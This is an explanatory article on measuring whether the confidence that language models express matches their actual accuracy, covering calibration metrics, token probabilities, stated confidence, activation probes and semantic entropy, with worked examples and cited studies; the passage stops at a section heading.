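# Matching the Confidence an AI Expresses to Its Measured Reliability

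## When a statement of confidence is accurate

A confidence signal is anything in or beside an AI output that indicates how likely the output is to be right, such as a percentage, a coloured label, a highlighted phrase, or words like "probably" and "I'm fairly sure". Wrong answers from AI systems often read just like right ones, so a signal that helped readers tell them apart would be useful. Researchers study how to produce such signals, how to check them against a record of right and wrong answers, and how people use them. Much of the methodology for checking them comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters have long compared predictions such as a "70% chance of rain" with how often it rained.

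In May 2025, the Swedish-language service of Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT answered, "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church", but Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) note in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* that the source ChatGPT cited contained the right name. The question was part of the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers. Copilot and Gemini gave Dutch media the same wrong name (RNZ, 2025).

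The accuracy of a confidence signal can be judged only over many answers. A single answer is either true or false, so it can't show whether a percentage such as 80% was accurate. A signal that marks a false answer "80%" may still be accurate, since one in five answers marked 80% should be wrong. If the system could work out that "0%" was the right mark, it would have done better to change the answer. Whether a signal is accurate also depends on what it is supposed to match.

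Some of the difficulty comes from how these systems write. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with the longer text. Each probability is for the next token, not for the finished sentence being true. Because of the randomness, the same question can also get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

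Many products add retrieval, a search step that fetches documents and gives their text to the model along with the question. This gives the model facts that its training did not supply, but it still generates the answer token by token, and nothing forces the answer to agree with the documents. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of search results, on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91% of the answers were correct with the Gemini 3 model, but the linked pages did not support 56% of those correct answers. Google says the study has "serious holes". razomua.media describes one error, in which the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Two of the three cited pages lacked the date, and the third gave two conflicting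 ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A system is perfectly calibrated if answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time, answers given at 20% are right 20% of the time, and so on for every level it uses. Write C for the confidence attached to an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then perfect calibration means

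$$P(Y=1 \mid C=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Discrimination, also called resolution, is how well a confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. A system can be calibrated but lack discrimination. Suppose Google printed "91% likely to be right" under every AI Overview. On searches like Oumi's, the label would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a reader find the wrong answers. Google's actual disclaimer doesn't help with that either, because it warns of possible mistakes under every overview.

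The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort N answers into M bins by their confidence, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and upward. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. Then average the gaps, giving each bin m a weight in proportion to the number of answers it holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

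An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect, but the score depends somewhat on the bins used to calculate it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) scored one confidence signal on a fixed set of 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

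$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%, while a right answer at 90% scores 0.01. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score for reporting p is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse.

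The Brier score also splits into parts, a result that Ghosh and colleagues trace to work by Murphy in 1973. Group the answers by the confidence p they carry. Let ȳₖ be the share of correct answers in group k and ȳ the share overall. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

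Despite its name, reliability here is an error, so lower is better. It measures the same mismatch as ECE, but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right, so changing the confidence scores does not affect it.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a separate measure of discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

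Three imaginary systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A attaches 60% confidence to every answer, as in an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). System B attaches 90% to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 30% to the other 50, 15 of them right. System C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but attaches 99% to the better group and 90% to the worse.

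| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 60% on all | 90% or 30% | 99% or 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.334 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of 0. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.24 for A and 0.15 for B. B's score is lower by its resolution, which is 0.3² = 0.09 because its two groups each lie 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.6. B's AUROC compares each of the 60 correct answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,575 pairs (45 × 35), and another 750 pairs are ties, which count half. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400, or about 0.81. For A, every pair is a tie, so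 its AUROC is 0.5.

System C has the worst Brier score of the three, but it is easier to fix than System A. Anyone with a record of C's past answers could turn it into System B by relabelling 99% as 90% and 90% as 30%. Relabelling can't help A, because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence signal is useful.

Real measurements show a contrast similar to the one between A and B. Ghosh and colleagues tested small models from the open Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, the models were right 28% of the time. Stated confidence, which a model writes when asked how sure it is, had an ECE of 0.033 after recalibration. Sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers that mean the same thing, had a worse ECE of 0.068. But sampling agreement had twice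 the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a good ECE largely because it stayed close to the average success rate, much as System A does. Giving 28% for every question would have produced a Brier score of about 0.20, so stated confidence did carry some information, though less than its ECE suggests. The models are small by current standards, and the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

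Yona and colleagues find that AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests of factual question answering. System B would be in the upper part of that range, still well short of the discrimination it would need to withhold its errors without also withholding many correct answers.

All these numbers hold only for the kinds of questions they were measured on. A system calibrated on trivia may be badly calibrated on tax law, because the share of right answers at each level of confidence can change with the subject. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods for measuring the uncertainty of language models and 22 of the test sets used to evaluate them. Seventeen of the 22 consisted of question answering or commonsense reasoning, but only 6.3% of the queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations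 with chatbots, were factual questions. Only one of the test sets deliberately included questions without a single settled answer. Such questions are common in medicine, where one of two patients with identical symptoms may have flu and the other allergies. The best possible confidence signal is then an intermediate value, and no system could reach an AUROC of 1. Devic and colleagues also found very little research on whether a better ECE or Brier score helps people make better decisions.

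### Matching the truth and matching the model's own certainty

Each of these measures compares the signal with an answer key. A signal can also have a different target, the model's own degree of certainty. The phrase sounds psychological, but Yona and colleagues give it a definition that anyone with access to the model can apply. Put the same question to the model k times, and let d be the number of these repeats that contradict the answer A that the reader saw. The model's certainty about A is the share of repeats that do not:

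$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=\frac{k-d}{k}$$

A model's certainty in a claim can be measured by asking it the same question repeatedly. Its certainty is 1 if none of the repeated answers contradicts the claim, and approaches 0 as more of them do. Wording that matches this figure expresses what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, whether or not the claim is true. They score the match separately for each claim in an answer.

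The two targets agree for Kalai's birthday. Three attempts gave three incompatible dates, so a signal that matched the model's certainty would have been low, and the answers were wrong. The targets could have disagreed on the Pope question. If ChatGPT had answered "Francis" in all of twenty repeats, its certainty would have been 1, and "I am sure it is Francis" would have reported that certainty faithfully even though the answer was false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

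Errors of this kind are not rare, at least in small models. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly, put them in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), reported a range of 9% to 43%. The first study's models had 7 to 27 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the share could be quite different in current systems. However, the study found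 no sign that size alone fixes the problem, since the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion one, and sometimes slightly more.

In these experiments, the same model was consistently right under one prompt and confidently wrong under another, so its certainty depends on both the model and the prompt. A faithful signal indicates how likely the model is to give the same answer if the reader asks again in the same way.

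Readers want the truth, but Yona and colleagues argue that a model's certainty is a more attainable target for its stated confidence. A model may lack the information to separate its true answers from its false ones, but its certainty can be computed, and a certainty of 0.6 can be expressed as a suitable hedge without anyone knowing whether the answer is correct. Checking the match requires only repeated answers, not an answer key. The researchers concede that others expect better methods to find a usable record of truth inside models, but they doubt that one exists for every obscure fact. Their case for feasibility is persuasive, but it is less helpful for judging the value to readers. That value depends on how often the answers a model is certain of are also true, which is a matter of calibration and discrimination.

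Stated confidence can also match how often a system is right without matching the model's own certainty. System A always states 60% confidence, which is calibrated to the truth. If its underlying model gives the same answer every time to some questions and many different answers to others, 60% misstates the model's certainty in both cases.

Yezza and colleagues apply another standard to an assistant's tone, which is that its certainty should be "warranted by the facts available to the assistant". The sentence about Francis fails that test, even if ChatGPT would have repeated it consistently, because the new Pope's name was in the source ChatGPT cited.

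## Token probabilities, stated confidence and internal activations

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how certain it is of its answer, but each repeat takes about as much computation as the first answer. Three other signals need only one answer, so they take less computation: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states when asked, and the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, but token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and reading activations requires access to the model itself.

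### Token probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Products shrink with length, though. An answer of six tokens, two at each of those levels, would get only 0.13. To compare short and long answers, researchers often use the geometric mean, also called the length-normalised score:

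$$s=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

For the three-token answer, this is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71, and the six-token answer also gets 0.71. Software usually works with the logarithms in the second form of the formula, so programmers call token probabilities "logprobs".

The geometric mean of a sentence's token probabilities can be high even when the most important token has a low probability. A ten-token sentence with nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.3 scores 0.88, although the name is the only part a reader would want to check.

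Token probabilities measure certainty about wording as well as fact. If someone asks who the Pope is, a model might give "Leo" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "Pope" 0.3 and "Robert" 0.15. All three can begin a correct answer, since Leo XIV was born Robert Prevost. The model is nearly certain of the fact, but "Leo" has a probability of only 0.5. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) criticise token-based methods for treating confidence in one sequence of tokens as confidence in the answer, which many other sequences could express.

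*LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents an auditing tool that colours each token by its probability, from dark green at 0.8 or more to red below 0.2. The tool is meant to show people without mathematical training where a model is "guessing". But it would colour "Leo" yellow, and the reader couldn't tell whether the model was uncertain about the fact or just had several good ways to start the sentence.

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the preceding text. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If that working ends in "so the answer is B", the token "B" will probably get a probability near 1, even if the working contains a mistake.

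*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most production APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, expose neither token probabilities nor internal activations. *LLM-FACETS* lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that return token probabilities, often as logarithms called logprobs, but not every model from these companies does so. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, lists logprobs as unsupported by the reasoning models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that the GPT-5 series does not support them. A user on Google's forum wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

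Providers likely restrict access to output probabilities partly because they fear copying. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that outsiders could use these probabilities to work out undisclosed details of a model's design and detect when a provider had changed the model. The researchers thought the benefits of this openness outweighed the harm. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) cites leading companies' restricted APIs as a sign that they already worry about model theft. It adds the threat of distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on an existing model's outputs.

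### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a closed model is to ask for one. With a widely used prompt from 2023, the model gives a short answer and a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right, and software extracts the number from the reply. In other methods, the model answers first and is asked for its confidence in a second message. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two further variants. In one, the model lists its two best candidate answers with a probability for each. In the other, it divides 100% among all the candidates, including "None of the above" for open questions. Both are used because a model that gives only one number can concentrate on the answer it already favors.

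*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that an AI model was better calibrated when it divided its probability among the possible answers. In a puzzle task, a person described a piece and the model had to pick it out of 24 similar-looking pieces. The model was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities of its action tokens averaged 0.97, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. Asking the model to spread its belief over the candidate pieces reduced the ECE to 0.15. With an AUROC of 0.65, the resulting confidence scores separated right choices from wrong ones only moderately well.

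When models state their confidence as a single number, the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. This is partly because models generate a stated confidence the same way they generate any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models start out with a narrow range of confidence values. This makes it harder for later training to correct their overconfidence, because the models rarely produce values outside that range.

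The model also does not seem to derive its stated confidence from the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations at the position just before the answer, which directly produce the probabilities of the answer's first token. If the model based its stated confidence on those probabilities, the stated number should have changed, but it did not. The activations that affected it came after the answer. The researchers conclude that the model separately assesses how well the answer fits the question. This would explain why stated confidence and token probabilities can differ for the same answer.

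*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured the bunching in current commercial models. Models from six companies searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Unless small differences, such as 97 versus 99, are informative, these scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. System A had the same weakness because it gave every answer the same score. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It rated 97 answers at 90 or above, of which 95% were right, and 20 answers in the 80s, of which 65% were right.

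The size of Sánchez's gaps is uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as a date written in a different style. When irrelevant documents were added to the folder, the six models together gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers graded wrong. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about 50%. Confident errors remained common under every grading Sánchez tried, but the figures for individual models are too uncertain to quote exactly.

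Calibration errors are larger on harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, choosing only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each before trying. The researchers then removed problems that had already been solved or were badly stated, which left 87. The model had given these an average probability of 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time or the 0.09 by answering 10%.

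The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The set-up also favoured overconfidence, since the model picked problems that it predicted it could solve and could not give a forecast below 50%. The model was forecasting its own success, which may be harder than judging whether a finished answer is correct.

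However, seeing the finished answer doesn't always improve a model's confidence estimate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after solving a problem. The later estimate was often better, but on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Writing out the reasoning apparently made the model more confident without making its confidence more informative. On trivia questions, the error was smaller and changed less.

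Hayes and colleagues pooled 1,953 answers by recent models to questions from 20 benchmarks, chosen so that strong models would make many mistakes. Stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610. Rescaling stated confidence against a record of past answers can remove most of the calibration error, but it does little to improve the AUROC.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests models that check summaries against the original article, and finds that stated confidence matches the verdict better in newer commercial models than in older ones. The prompt includes the warning, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." The result concerns only the match between a model's stated confidence and its own verdict, so a model can do well on this measure and still judge a summary incorrectly.

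### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another method, often called P(True), combines questioning the model with reading token probabilities. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The software then reads the probability of the token "True" instead of relying on the reply itself. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) traces this method to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022.

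P(True) avoids much of the wording problem, because the many ways of phrasing an answer no longer compete with each other. "True" and "true" can still be separate tokens. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), who use the same idea to check claims in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, therefore add up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict:

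$$p_T=\sum_{w\in\mathcal{T}}P(w\mid c),\qquad p_F=\sum_{w\in\mathcal{F}}P(w\mid c)$$

Here c is the claim, 𝒯 is the set of tokens that mean "true" and ℱ is the set of tokens that mean "false". The certainty score is the gap between the total probabilities of the two sets, unless the two most likely tokens both mean "true" or both mean "false", in which case the score is 1. This exception can overstate certainty. For example, if "True" has probability 0.40, "true" 0.31 and "False" 0.29, the score is 1 even though the gap is 0.42.

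Wang and colleagues combine this score with one that measures whether the model's explanations contradict each other when it first assumes the claim is true and then assumes it is false. The combination captured signal that each score alone missed, and on scientific claims checked by Gemini 2.5 Pro it had an ECE of 0.129, against 0.235 for stated confidence.

P(True) needs access to token probabilities, and it relies on the model that made a mistake to detect it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that the correlation with correctness was only 0.19 for P(True) and 0.21 for stated confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the correlation for P(True) was 0.12, and stated confidence was barely usable because the software could extract a number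 in only three cases.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict from this list whether an answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a typical recipe:

1. For each question, take one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably an error that the model itself produced.
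2. Feed the question and answer to the model and record the hidden state h of the last token at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b so that the following formula gives high values for correct answers and low values for incorrect ones:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

4. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions, and test the probe on questions it has not seen.

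The result looks like a probability but isn't necessarily calibrated, because half the training examples in this recipe are correct by design, while a system in use may be right far more or far less often.

Probes can also predict success before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks. Other results are much weaker. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions gave an AUROC of at most 0.59.

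A probe uses whatever correlates with correctness in its training data, which may have little to do with truth. In the programming study, the length of the task description alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. The researchers removed the part of each hidden state that length could explain, to make sure the probe was picking up something else. Developers can only remove the clues they think of. If a probe has learned that a certain kind of question is easy, it may fail on a new subject where such questions are hard.

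Evidence is mixed on whether probes transfer between domains. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that a direction in the hidden states that separated true from false statements carried over from one domain of facts to another. A 2025 study found that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, but failed between different types of task. The study concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness rather than a universal one. The two results are compatible if facts about cities and facts about chemistry count as similar tasks. They give little reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to work on legal reasoning.

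Some of what a probe detects is also visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens reached 0.641. The probe's gain over this classifier was about half its gain over crude features such as length, which scored 0.515, so comparing it only with those features would have overstated what the activations added.

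For closed models, where probes are not an option, a promising alternative is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Hayes and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters to read a question and an answer and estimate whether the answer is correct. On the 1,953 answers for which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610, their model reached 0.863. Adding or removing words like "maybe" barely changed its performance. Its input included labels naming the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer, and without them the AUROC was 0.813. Like a probe, it needs thousands of graded answers for training, and Hayes and colleagues warn that its probabilities may be miscalibrated on new kinds of data.

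### How the measurement changes the result

Studies comparing these signals have reached different conclusions about which is best. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five versions of each prompt, using 500 questions for every combination of model, dataset and prompt. Three datasets were text classification tasks: film review sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The other two were multiple-choice exams, ARC-Challenge and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters. To measure stated confidence, they sent the model a follow-up message asking for a number between 0 and 1.

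On MMLU-Pro, all five of the main models claimed far more confidence than their results justified:

| Model | Share correct | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. This pattern held when the request was reworded to ask for a percentage. On the four easier datasets, neither stated confidence nor token confidence was consistently better. Stated confidence looks worst where a model is usually wrong, because it stays high while accuracy falls.

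The prompt could also stop the signal from working altogether. Under one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the film reviews, although it did much better under most other versions. An average over all five prompts would have hidden this failure. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy also fell from 75% to 28% when Karmakar and Chatterjee put the instruction before a news item instead of next to the request for an answer. A confidence signal calibrated under the more accurate layout would be badly wrong under the other.

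Measured calibration also depends on whether token confidence is defined as the plain probability of the answer letter or as its share of the probability given to all valid letters. If a model is about to begin with "Let's think", the letter "B" may have a tiny probability but still hold nearly all of the probability given to valid letters. For Mistral 7B on one version of the film review task, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.891 with the plain probability and 0.066 with the share. Across all 125 combinations for the five main models, the choice of definition changed the ECE by 0.149 on average.

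Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated such effects by holding the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU), for a total of 20 settings. Each model gave a short answer and a probability, and the researchers kept both. They then measured the answer's token probability, using the geometric mean, while changing only the text before the answer.

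Their comparison follows what they call the alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer by the model to the same question. When they broke this rule by measuring the token probability of the official answer instead of the model's own, the token score seemed to discriminate better, with an AUROC of 0.783 instead of 0.757. This improvement has no practical use because it depends on the answer key, which nobody has when a real user asks a question.

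Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit had a milder problem of this kind. One piece of their software identified the letter whose probability they measured, while another determined whether the answer was correct, and the two sometimes parsed the same reply differently. When both used the same definition, the average change in ECE shrank from 0.149 to 0.114.

Kim and Kang's main result is that the preceding text can determine whether the token score or stated confidence performs better. After the question alone, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answers, it rose to 0.757, above stated confidence. The token score improved in all 20 settings. Measured by ECE, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20. Larger models, up to Qwen 2.5 72B, showed the same shift.

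Most of the change in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short guess, and hardly any from the request for a probability. This fits the earlier point about wording, since a model asked a bare question may be about to write a full sentence, which gives a correct one-word answer a low probability. When the models had to choose a letter from a list, which leaves little freedom of wording, the shift was small for four of the five. The finding may help to explain why a 2023 study favoured stated confidence while a 2024 study favoured token probabilities on less common questions.

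Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by giving the models ready-made answers and asking how likely each was to be right. The models gave the official answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. Between two correct spellings of the same answer, they favored the more familiar one by twice as much, 0.114. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the official one.

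It is safest for developers to measure a signal under the exact prompt in which they will use it. In Kim and Kang's experiment, identical answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A rule that warns the reader when the score is below 0.5 would flag most answers in the first case and far fewer in the second.

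## Agreement among repeated answers

A token probability depends on an answer's wording as well as its meaning. Sampling agreement avoids this problem by comparing the meanings of repeated answers. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed models that return no token probabilities.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, the measure of how much those meanings vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on more models and added a version that only counts answers. That version has three steps:

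1. Ask the model the same question k times, separately and with random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by k to get the group's share, p. The largest share is the sampling agreement, and the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Seven answers give 1986, two give 1987 and one gives 1985. The agreement is 0.7, and the entropy is

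$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, if they all mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ in meaning. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If all three minority answers had been 1987, the agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61.

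Both scores describe the whole set of answers. If the reader sees one of the two answers that give 1987, the share supporting it is 0.2, not 0.7. A product should therefore show the majority answer or report the share for the answer it shows.

The original version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each wording counts separately, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one.

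In tests of six open models on five sets of questions, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well. Even the number of different meanings is informative. In Kuhn and colleagues' test on trivia, ten answers contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

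### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The software attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" both entail "1998", so if one-way entailment were enough, these contradictory dates could end up in the same group through the vaguer answer. The two-way rule keeps all three answers apart, but it can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others just the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as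 a likely error.

Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to judge entailment. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model was correct about 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on questions about a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, with a prompt asking whether one answer entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group, and it starts a new group if it matches none.

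Two correct answers can also fail the two-way test because they present information in a different order, as two descriptions of heating ice do in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024). Instead of sorting answers into groups, that paper proposes measuring the average similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them by the distance between embeddings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), grouping by entailment and grouping by embeddings matched a human rater's groups about equally well. Embeddings may be riskier for answers that differ only in a name or a year, since their embeddings can be very similar.

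### Checking long answers sentence by sentence

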